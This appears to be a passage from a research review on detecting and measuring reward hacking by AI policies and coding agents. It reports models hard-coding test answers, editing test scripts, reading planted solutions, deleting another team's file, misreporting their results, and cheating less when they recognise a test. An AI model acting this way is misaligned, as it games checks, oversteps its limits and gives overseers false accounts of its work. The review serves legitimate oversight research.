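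Researchers can test a detector on runs where they know when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training logs, with the question, answer and score at each step, and tries to work out when exploitation began. The agent has roughly the information that a developer would have. It can be graded more precisely on some runs than on others. In the format run, the estimated start varies by 142 steps depending on the choice of thresholds, so a detector that reports step 440 could be on time or more than 100 steps late. In one of the medical runs, the estimates range only from step 91 to step 95, so a detector that reports a step 20 steps after that is clearly late.

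Stopping training as soon as exploitation starts may also be too early. In 33 of the 42 runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, exploitation began before the policy's accuracy in training peaked. A policy can keep learning from the judge's correct verdicts while it exploits the mistaken ones.

Wang and colleagues' results on HealthBench fit this. The untrained policy scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned to exploit the chosen words still improved to 44.4, and the one that learned to exploit the blessings improved to 43.2. Only the self-praising policy fell below the untrained score, to 36.1.

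In this environment, Wang and colleagues know the truth only about the bonus. The underlying score comes from an ordinary model judge, and if a policy exploits that judge's natural faults, the reference will not record it. A detector could therefore find every planted exploit and still miss the natural ones, which are what developers need to find. Natural exploits may also be harder to detect than a fixed phrase that adds half a point every time.

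Researchers can also test reviewers by planting faults in the outputs. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test in which model reviewers checked answers that relied on a clause no longer in force, along with matching correct answers. Two reviewers seemed to catch 62% and 76% of the faults. When they also had to give the right reason, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. They had also flagged a large share of the correct answers, so some of their catches were luck. Deciding whether a reason is right is difficult, and a human checker agreed with the automatic scoring in only 35 of 50 cases.

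### Predicting the first exploit before training

With an answer key, researchers can test whether a judge's faults predict how a policy will exploit it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares automatic graders on texts that cite rules to support a decision and whose true scores are known exactly. The paper measures how often a grader prefers the worse of two texts, counting a tie as half an error. A grader that ignored padding had an error of 20.8% because it favoured texts that cited everything. Randomly misreading 5% of the citations added only 4.3 points. In training, the grader that ignored padding gave nearly perfect scores while the true score fell away from them. A consistent fault is thus more dangerous than random noise because the policy can learn to exploit it.

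But a judge may have many consistent faults, and a policy can learn only those it comes across. Lyu and colleagues, who trained a small model against judges that sometimes accept nonsense, reasoned that two things must happen before training can reinforce an exploit. The policy has to produce it, and the judge has to accept it. They multiplied the two rates by the number of answers in each training step, which was 256:

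expected rewards per step = 256 × share of answers with the exploit × share of these that the judge accepts

One run covered two exploits: claiming that "advanced algorithms" have shown the answer to be correct, and stating that unnamed theorems prove it.

| Exploit | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
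| Unnamed theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The policy used the first exploit first, as expected from the product. Someone who had tested only the judge would have expected the second. The policy began exploiting the first at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had used a formula fitted to earlier runs to predict that this would happen around step 82, and most likely between steps 44 and 153.

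In their main experiment, exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 runs, and the first exploit was the one with the highest product in all 12. The exploit the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. The more accurate judge happened to accept more nonsense answers. The policy never exploited any judge on easy problems. The judge accepts most answers to those problems, so an accepted exploit scores little above its group's average and training reinforces it less.

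Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 exploits, far too few for training to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues therefore added exploits to the examples used to prepare the policy, so that about a quarter of the examples contained them. All 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent tests. However, six later runs with only two exploits, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, also came out as predicted. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one exploit with a rule, and the prediction was right in three.

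The product predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six later runs, the second exploit had replaced the first by the end of training. Once most answers contain the same exploit, a rarer one that the judge accepts more often scores above the average and starts to spread.

A developer could make a similar calculation for medical advice before training, by counting how many of a few thousand answers contain a useless disclaimer and asking experts how often the judge gives it undeserved credit. The product of these two rates would be a rougher guide here, because a disclaimer adds a few points to an answer that may otherwise be good or bad, whereas nonsense in place of an answer earns either the whole reward or nothing. Wang and colleagues' odds ratio suggests that it also matters which kind of answer usually has the disclaimer. The developer can only include exploits that someone has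 already thought of.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

If a judge gives an answer a high score for its content, the score should stay high when the layout changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) introduces a detector based on this idea, the Evaluator Stress Test.

The test has four steps:

1. A program makes five versions of the answer with a different layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. The length stays within 5% of the original.
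2. It makes five more versions that keep the layout but paraphrase the content or reduce it to the key information.
3. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning has changed too much.
4. The judge scores all the versions, and the program calculates how far the score drops on average when the layout changes (*F*) and when the content changes (*C*).

The test then calculates the share of the total drop that comes from layout:

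*G* = *F* / (*F* + *C*)

The original formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The test flags an answer if *G* is above about 0.6. In one example, a clear and concise summary lost 0.08 points when the layout changed and 0.15 when the content changed. *G* is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.15) = 0.35, so the test does not flag it. Human raters scored this summary about as highly as the judge did.

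In another example, a repetitive summary full of bullet points lost 0.31 points when the layout changed. Its score rose by 0.12 when the content changed, so *C* is −0.12 and *G* is 0.31 / 0.19 = 1.6. The test correctly flags the summary, but *G* is outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues describe, which holds only if neither change raises the score. If the two effects nearly cancel, *G* becomes very large or negative and means very little. Looking at *F* and *C* separately is safer.

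Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors. One checks whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings, and the other looks for invalid reasoning behind correct answers. They compared the results with human labels on 1,200 cases, of which 17.1% were exploits. The full system caught 75.2% of the exploits, and 71.7% of its flags were correct. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures, 78.6% and 74.2%, which match the best single combination of task and judge.

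The system flagged 75.2% of exploits and wrongly flagged about 6.2% of honest answers. It would therefore flag 0.171 × 75.2% + 0.829 × 6.2% = 18.0% of all answers, which is close to the true exploit rate of 17.1%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the missed exploits and false alarms almost cancel out at this rate. If 5% of answers were exploits, the same system would flag 9.6%, and if 40% were, it would flag 33.8%. A trial should therefore use several known exploit rates, because a close match at one rate does not show that a method will measure a change correctly.

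False alarms are more likely when the rewriting goes wrong. The new layouts failed the automatic checks in 5.8% of cases, and the false-alarm rate in those cases was 18.3%. Passing the checks doesn't guarantee that the new version is equivalent to the original. Human reviewers agreed that the two were equivalent in only 87% of a sample.

The test can also wrongly count a useful layout as an exploit. Suppose an answer to the patient with a stent lists the symptoms that need urgent care under a clear heading, where a patient in a hurry can find them faster than in a long paragraph. If the judge rewards the list for this reason, the score will drop when the list becomes a paragraph, and the drop will look like evidence of an exploit. Akter and colleagues found the same difficulty in instruction-following tasks, where added headings were sometimes a real improvement. Measuring how quickly readers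 find the information in each version would show whether the layout helps.

The stress test misses most exploits that don't depend on layout. On its own, it caught 76.4% of exploits that used formatting, but only 18.3% of invented citations, 14.2% of confident falsehoods and 11.7% of answers that flattered the user by agreeing. Moving a fake citation from a bullet point to a paragraph hardly changes the judge's score, so the test usually misses it. The detector that tracks agreement with human ratings caught 67% to 71% of these non-formatting exploits.

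The test is therefore well suited to cases like the one in *When the Judge Gets Played*, where headings and bullet points alone made a judge accept more wrong answers. It would miss most of the exploits that do the greatest harm in research and advice.

### From answer keys to advice and research

A method that fails on mathematics deserves little trust on essays, where exploits are usually harder to recognise. If the reference judges miss most exploits when the correct answer is a single number, we have no reason to expect them to do better with a business plan. Success on mathematics is weaker evidence than failure, because the method may depend on something that judged tasks lack.

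Zhou's remedy for exploitable judges is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, against 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the answer. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate, here about 7%. The weakness of this test is that the judge was much better at the task than the policy, because only the judge could reason step by step. In the programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge became easier to exploit when it had to write its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

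The comparison also requires that a question have one correct answer. Two good research plans for the same question may have almost nothing in common, so a judge that rejected every plan unlike its own would reject most of the good ones. A judge could instead commit to a list of points that a good plan must cover. Zhou leaves this to future work. A policy might still learn to mention the points without dealing with them properly.

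The general pattern carries over to advice. In a medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training raised the policy's coverage of the rubric and lowered its score on criteria written by physicians. The size of both changes depended on which model graded the answers. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, coverage rose by 5.5 points and the score on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1. With Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the score on the physicians' criteria fell by only 8.2. Only expert ratings could show which grader was closer to the truth, whereas on a mathematics task the answer key would show it.

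Researchers should not reuse error rates measured on one task for another. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a large model checked medical conversations for reward hacking, using a description of the evaluator and a list of manipulative behaviours. It caught 14.1% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 3.2% of honest answers. The published figures imply that about 39% of the 1,015 answers were exploits, but the model would have flagged only about 7% of all answers. If researchers had assumed the 75% sensitivity that Akter and colleagues measured on other tasks, they would have estimated the exploit rate at about 6%.

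Correcting for the true error rates would give an estimate that is right on average but very imprecise. Sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1, is only 0.109 for this detector, so the correction multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about nine.

Exploits of taste or argument are the hardest to test in this way. Lyu and colleagues' exploits replace the whole answer, and an answer consisting of one bracket is indisputably wrong. But an essay can mislead through selection, as when a policy learns to cite five sound studies in favour of a treatment and omit three equally sound ones against it. Every sentence is true, every citation exists, and changing the layout doesn't affect the score. Without information about the omitted studies, a judge has no basis for lowering the score. With style, there may be no hidden fact at all. If a policy learns to write in a solemn tone that the judge scores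 highly but half of readers dislike, no answer key can determine whether the tone is an exploit.

Researchers can test some exploits of argument by giving the policy a task whose correct answer they know but the judge does not. For example, they could generate patient records with a formula in which a drug has no effect but patients who take it are younger and therefore recover more often. The policy writes a report on whether the drug works, and the judge grades the report without seeing the formula. If the judge's scores rise during training while more of the reports wrongly recommend the drug, the policy is learning to make a false conclusion persuasive. Researchers can then measure what share of these reports the experts, auditors and reference judges catch. This task would be closer to real research than school mathematics is, but it would cover only mistakes that someone knew how to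 build into the data.

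## Why exploits are easier to count in coding

Programming tasks usually come with an automatic check, so researchers can count many exploits without asking for anyone's opinion. They can hide some of the tests from the model, record which files it changes and run its program again on new inputs. They can also set a task whose tests no legitimate solution can pass, so that every pass is an exploit. In these cases the model exploits a test suite instead of a model judge.

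### From a hard-coded answer to its detection

Suppose a policy has to write a program that counts the prime numbers below a given number *n*. It can see three tests, which require the answers 4 for *n* = 10, 25 for *n* = 100 and 168 for *n* = 1,000. The policy submits a program that returns these answers for these three values of *n* and 0 for any other value, and the program passes all three tests.

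The researchers hold back two more tests, *n* = 47 (answer 14) and *n* = 50 (answer 15). The program fails both by returning 0. These failures alone don't prove an exploit, because an honest program can fail hidden tests too. A program that mistakenly counts *n* when *n* is prime would pass the three visible tests, since 10, 100 and 1,000 are not prime, but would return 15 for *n* = 47.

To tell the two programs apart, the researchers write a slow, reliable program that checks every number for divisors, and compare its answers with theirs for every *n* from 1 to 2,000. The honest program is wrong only for the 303 values of *n* that are prime. The hard-coded program is right only five times, for the three visible tests and for *n* = 1 and 2, where the answer happens to be 0. Anyone who opens the hard-coded program's file will see the list of answers.

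The policy could also have changed the expected answer in the test file to match a faulty program, or altered the script so that it always reports success. A record of edited files would show either change immediately. It would not reveal the list of answers, because the policy only had to read the tests, not edit them, to write that list.

### Three checks compared with human review

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared these methods on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. It tested three coding agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, the visible tests and the script that runs them, and could edit all of these. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, to a maximum of ten,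 without telling the agents. Model judges also read the final programs, and a person reviewed the suspicious cases.

On the 145 problems with clear instructions, the review confirmed five exploits in 435 runs. Nine programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Two of these were exploits, three were crude shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that each failed just one hidden test. The hidden tests caught only those two of the five exploits. Two others came from Claude Code, which hard-coded so few answers that its programs failed even the visible tests. In the fifth, Gemini CLI altered the test script but submitted a correct program.

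Edit detection caught that fifth case. In the other runs it flagged, Gemini CLI had solved the problem correctly and then deleted the test script. Gabor and colleagues think the agent had learned in training to tidy up its own test files, so they did not count the deletions as reward hacking.

The model judges did best. On the clear problems, Codex and Claude Code produced only four confirmed exploits. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on these two agents' work, GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed all four exploits. But even a judge that misses half of all exploits would catch all four about 6% of the time. People reviewed only a few of the programs that nothing had flagged, so the count probably leaves out any exploit that every check missed.

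Nine further problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Each model judge disagreed with the human reviewer on three or four of the 18 programs that Codex and Claude Code wrote for these problems, and the researchers consider nearly all of GPT-5's errors debatable. So when a coding task is unclear, counting exploits becomes a matter of opinion.

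The measured rate also depends on the definition of reward hacking. Claude Code hard-coded answers to 2.1% of the clear problems and submitted crude shortcuts for another 20.7%, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these shortcuts misaligned but do not count them as reward hacking. Including them would raise Claude Code's rate to 22.8%.

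### Tasks that only an exploit can pass

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures exploits without a detector by using tests that contradict the written description of the task. In the prime-number example, the task would still be to count the primes below *n*, but the test for *n* = 100 would require 26 instead of 25. A correct program fails this test. To pass, a policy has to treat 100 as a special case or tamper with the test, so the pass rate is the exploit rate.

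*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four recent models on both benchmarks. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 exploited the tests in 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks.

Neither figure measures how often these models exploit tests in ordinary work. An impossible task can't be passed honestly, whereas a strong model can solve many of EvilGenie's problems properly. It may also be reasonable for a model to follow the test and treat the description as out of date. Passes can be counted exactly, but whether a pass breaks the rules depends on what the model was told to do when the test and the description conflict.

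### Planted exploits

Researchers can also plant a shortcut and have software record whether the model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this outside coding, in 21 text games such as Wordle and Battleship. The model had access to a few files that, depending on the game, contained the answer, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's instructions, which the model could read or change. A program handled every action and flagged those that met a condition fixed in advance, such as opening the answer file.

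Twelve models played each game in five series of three. On average, they used a planted exploit in 17.2% of series, with rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A series counted if the model used an exploit in any of its three games, so the share of individual games with an exploit could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The rate also depended on the kind of exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the planted bugs less than any other model (8%) but changed the opponent's instructions far more than any other (31.4%).

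*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the same method to 89 coding and command-line tasks. The researchers put each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and installed software that recorded any access to them. With no warning, GPT-5.6-sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, GPT-5.6-sol's rate fell to 15.9% but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt told the models not to read the folder, GPT-5.6-sol never did, but Gemini did in 16.3% of tasks.

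The software reliably records access, but someone still has to decide whether access is an exploit. A note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. This run is counted the same as one in which a model silently copied the solution.

If every flag is a real exploit, the detector's specificity is 1, and the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very simple:

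*r* = *f* / *Se*

Here *r* is the true exploit rate, *f* the flagged rate and *Se* the sensitivity. Since sensitivity cannot exceed 1, the true rate is at least as high as the flagged rate. The researchers also describe their rates as lower bounds, because a model may exploit a flaw that nobody planted. If a model judge raises false alarms, its flagged rate may be above or below the true rate, so it is not a reliable lower bound.

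### Current rates and what they count

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of leading models, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

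These scenarios are not strictly coding tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It crossed a boundary to reach its goal, although it did not fool a test.

Models with the same average over scenarios can also behave very differently. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. The first model is much riskier for a user whose work resembles that one scenario.

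The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt, successful or not, to act outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. Every model analysed made such attempts in some runs, and the rate showed no clear trend as models became more capable. A model judge identified the attempts from the full record of each run, and AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the judge may have missed some.

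AISI also asked the models whether they had cheated. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Greenblatt had found that models generally admitted cheating when he asked. Because these findings differ, auditors should not rely on admissions to count exploits.

Another cybersecurity study shows how much the denominator matters. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks and had every run audited. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the task honestly in 26.1%. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of passes, and Kouremetis reports the second figure. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The two studies differ in their models and denominators, and probably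 in how closely the auditors looked, so they do not show that cheating rose a hundredfold.

| Test | Rate | What it counts | Strictly coding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie, run by Roth and colleagues | at most 2% for four models | tasks with reward hacking | yes |
| ImpossibleBench, run by Roth and colleagues | 78–100% for the same four | impossible tasks passed | yes |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | 15.9% for GPT-5.6-sol, 59.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | tasks in which the model opened planted files after a general warning | yes, with command-line work |
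| Hack-Verifiable Environments | 17.2% on average | series of three games with a planted exploit | no, text games |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% to 62.8% | runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios | no, mixed agent tasks |
| Kouremetis | 37.1% on average | passes that involved cheating | no, cybersecurity |

Most of these rates describe agents working alone, and agents in teams may behave differently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. A low rate for single agents is therefore weak evidence that agents will rarely cheat in a team whose members can see one another's work.

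### Shortcuts in the data

Some exploits need a judge even when a computer can calculate the true score. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data for three machine-learning tasks. In one task, the same entities (such as users or devices) appeared in both the training data and the public test. If the task is to predict household electricity use, for example, a program can do well on the public test by looking up each household's average in the training data, but that average doesn't help with a new household. A hidden test of new households exposes the shortcut.

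Seven agents attempted the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged each run from the code, the records of the agent's work and both test scores. On average, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and they agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. But they matched human reviewers on only 76% of a deliberately hard sample, so their agreement with each other overstates their accuracy on difficult cases. The 76% applies only to that sample. If hard cases made up a fifth of all runs and the judges were right about the rest, they would match human reviewers on about 95% of runs.

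The hidden test scores support the judges' verdicts overall. In the two tasks that required predicting a number, the error on the hidden test was typically 1.005 higher than on the public test for runs the judges classified as reward hacking, and 0.012 higher for the rest. But the judges had seen these scores, so this isn't an independent check.

In the third task, the correct labels were random coin flips, so no honest method could predict them. The agents often read the labels in the public test and used them to choose between programs, although their instructions forbade this. The judges were told that reading the labels did not count as reward hacking unless the final program used the leaked labels. They classified 11.7% and 21.0% of these runs as reward hacking, and a count of every broken rule would have been higher.

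Runs in which an agent did little work also affect the rate. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of the seven, at 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the 79 runs where it recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

### Programs that pass every test

A program can pass the hidden tests and still not solve the problem. In three EvilGenie runs, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that passed every visible and hidden test but did not work for all valid inputs. The hidden tests were a random selection from the original ones, so they had the same gaps. In the prime-number example, a policy could write a program that counts correctly up to 10,000 and returns a rough estimate beyond that. If no visible or hidden test goes above 10,000, the program will pass them all. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing hidden tests separately, with unusual and very large inputs.

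A program that always gives the right answer may still be insecure, too slow for its job or too tangled for anyone to change safely. Researchers can write automatic tests for speed and some security faults, but someone has to judge whether other programmers will be able to maintain the code. A low exploit rate on hidden tests applies only to the qualities those tests measure.

### Temptations that a model recognises

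A model that recognises a planted exploit as a test may avoid it, which would make the measured rate too low. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious planted shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

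This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have been a hint about what the evaluator wanted, as the linked definition may have been in Hoang's chess test. In either case, 7% would be a poor estimate of what Fable 5.2 does when nobody mentions a test.

The 34% may be too low as well, because the model could sometimes have recognised the test without being told. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for the related model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour,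 or in which direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5.2 also recognised 43% of peralice's original runs as tests and took the shortcut in 7% of those. To reach 34% overall, it would have had to take the shortcut in about 54% of the other runs (0.43 × 7% + 0.57 × 54% ≈ 34%). That is about the same as Fable 5.1's rate, so on these assumptions Fable 5.2 would be no more honest than Fable 5.1 when it does not suspect a test.

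On a wider set of planted environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first, peralice took some of the flagged runs for grading errors because Fable 5.2's description of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers Fable 5.2 reported differed from those in its code.

peralice also tried a programming task with a flaw that had not been planted as a temptation. Fable 5.2 exploited it, moving work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tuning the program to the test data. One task can't establish a rate, but researchers could repeat the comparison on many tasks with accidental flaws. If a model rarely takes planted shortcuts but often exploits accidental ones, its rate on planted tests is too low to describe its ordinary work.

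## Comparing coding with research, writing and advice

Recorded exploit rates alone can't show whether AI systems exploit their graders more often in coding or in judged work, because the rates depend on how many exploits researchers could find as well as how many there were. Researchers can check coding with hidden tests and file logs, but for advice they may have only a reader's opinion. Comparing the recorded rates directly can therefore make the area with fewer exploits appear to have more.

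### How unequal detection changes the order

Suppose that 5% of coding outputs are exploits and the checks catch 90% of them, giving a recorded rate of 4.5%. Suppose also that 15% of advice outputs are exploits but reviewers catch only 20% of them, giving a recorded rate of 3%. Coding looks worse even though advice has three times coding's true rate. Without false alarms, this reversal happens whenever the ratio of the two sensitivities (here 90/20, or 4.5) is larger than the ratio of the true rates (here 15/5, or 3).

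False alarms raise the recorded rate. If the reviewers also flag 10% of honest advice, they wrongly flag 8.5% of all the advice (10% of 85%), and the recorded rate rises to 11.5%. Advice then correctly looks worse than coding, but about three-quarters of the flags are mistakes. If only 2% of the advice were exploits, the same reviewers would record 10.2%, and advice would look more than twice as bad as coding even though it was better.

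| | True rate | Recorded rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5% | 4.5% | −0.5 points |
| Advice, no false alarms | 15% | 3% | −12 points |
| Advice, false alarms on 10% of honest outputs | 15% | 11.5% | −3.5 points |
| Advice with few exploits, same false alarms | 2% | 10.2% | +8.2 points |

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a general formula for these errors, which epidemiologists have long used to compare groups of patients. With *r* as the true rate, *Se* as the sensitivity and *Sp* as the specificity, the error in each domain is

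*b* = (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *r*) − (1 − *Se*)*r*

The first term is false alarms and the second is missed exploits. The recorded difference between two domains is off by the difference between their errors. In the first example, advice is truly 10 points worse than coding, but the errors differ by −11.5 points, so advice appears 1.5 points better.

If an imperfect but better-than-chance detector had the same sensitivity and specificity in both domains, it would correctly show which had the higher exploitation rate but understate the difference. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.5.

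A scorer with high overall accuracy can still get a comparison wrong. Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, using six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with a separate model rater 92% of the time. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. Crayton then compared two of the prompts on 300 matched cases. Telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt when measured by the scorer, but by 2.3 points when measured by the rater, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The rater was also a model, so its figure may be wrong too.

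### What researchers need to know first

To say which domain has more exploitation, researchers need to know the sensitivity and specificity of their checks in each domain, measured on outputs from the policies they are comparing. They can then use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct each domain's recorded rate.

Error rates from one domain are a poor guide to another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested detectors on kinds of exploit they had not been trained to find, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors for flattery and excessive length worked fairly well on each other's cases, scoring 0.75 to 0.77. Scores were lower, at 0.55 to 0.62, when either the training or the test involved gaming code.

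The 20% sensitivity in the advice example is realistic. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions recognised only about 18% to 22% of failure patterns. These included failures of any kind, and exploits that a policy has learned to hide could be harder to find. In Greenblatt's experience, write-ups of difficult work sometimes fooled AI reviewers, which suggests that sensitivity is lower where checking is hard. *Catching One in Five* adds that when a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate. A study that finds no exploits in advice therefore has to show that its reviewers could have found some.

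Researchers should measure sensitivity on fresh examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a set of 15 software directories, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

A low false-alarm rate matters most where exploits are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 raises the measured rate by 90%. A coding study that reports a rate below 1% therefore needs a person to confirm each flag, or a check that almost never raises a false alarm.

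### Differences in units, pressure and tasks

Even with perfect detection, two studies may count different things. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts an attempted exploit whether or not it raised the score, because a monitor should flag the attempt. A failed attempt in coding leaves commands in a log, while in advice, padding that failed to impress the judge looks like ordinary bad writing. Comparing attempted exploits in coding with successful ones in advice would make coding look worse than it is.

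A model can exploit its grader less often than other models and still inflate its score more. *SpecBench* (2026) reports results for three models on Kernel-Bench, a set of problems about writing fast code for graphics chips. GPT-5.1-Codex exploited the fewest tasks, 70.5% compared with 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but had the largest average gap between measured and real scores.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested the same models in three coding settings and five others. It compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair had received further training with reinforcement learning, mostly to improve its reasoning. After this training, the exploit rate was on average 301% higher in the coding settings and 43% higher in the others.

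These percentages don't show which domain has more exploits. A rise from 5% to 20% is a 300% increase and a rise from 35% to 50% is a 43% increase, but both are 15 points. The settings also use different measures. In a coding setting based on a faulty test, the rate is the share of runs that pass the test. In a customer service setting, it is how much more often the model withholds a rating link from angry customers than from friendly ones, so a model that withholds the link from 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones scores 20%. In one of the settings classed as coding, the model fills in data files, and the exploit is to invent a summary of a missing article. None of the five other settings has a judge grading an essay or advice.

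Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the coding rates rose more because much of the models' training was in coding. If so, the larger rise partly reflects heavier optimisation in coding. *SpecBench* also reports that the gap between measured and real scores widens as agents take more steps. Comparing a heavily trained coding policy with a lightly trained advice policy would mostly show the effect of the extra training.

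The choice of tasks can matter more than the domain. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mainly software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often, in at least 30% of runs, on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, although both sets are technical. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, but the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), every model tested had a lower exploit rate on difficult programming problems than on easier ones, probably because exploits were harder to carry out.

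### Finding more by searching more

METR also searched the two sets differently. On RE-Bench, staff first inspected unusually high scores. When they found cheating, they read every run on that family of tasks and found far more cases, many of them failed attempts. On HCAST, a model screened the runs and people reviewed those it flagged. Part of the 43-fold difference may therefore come from the different search methods. When METR tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs of another model, the two methods together found five exploits. Checking high scores missed two of them, and the screening model missed one.

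Medical researchers call this problem detection bias, which *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* defines as a systematic difference between groups in how a study determines outcomes. For example, doctors may monitor patients on a new drug more closely and so find more side effects.

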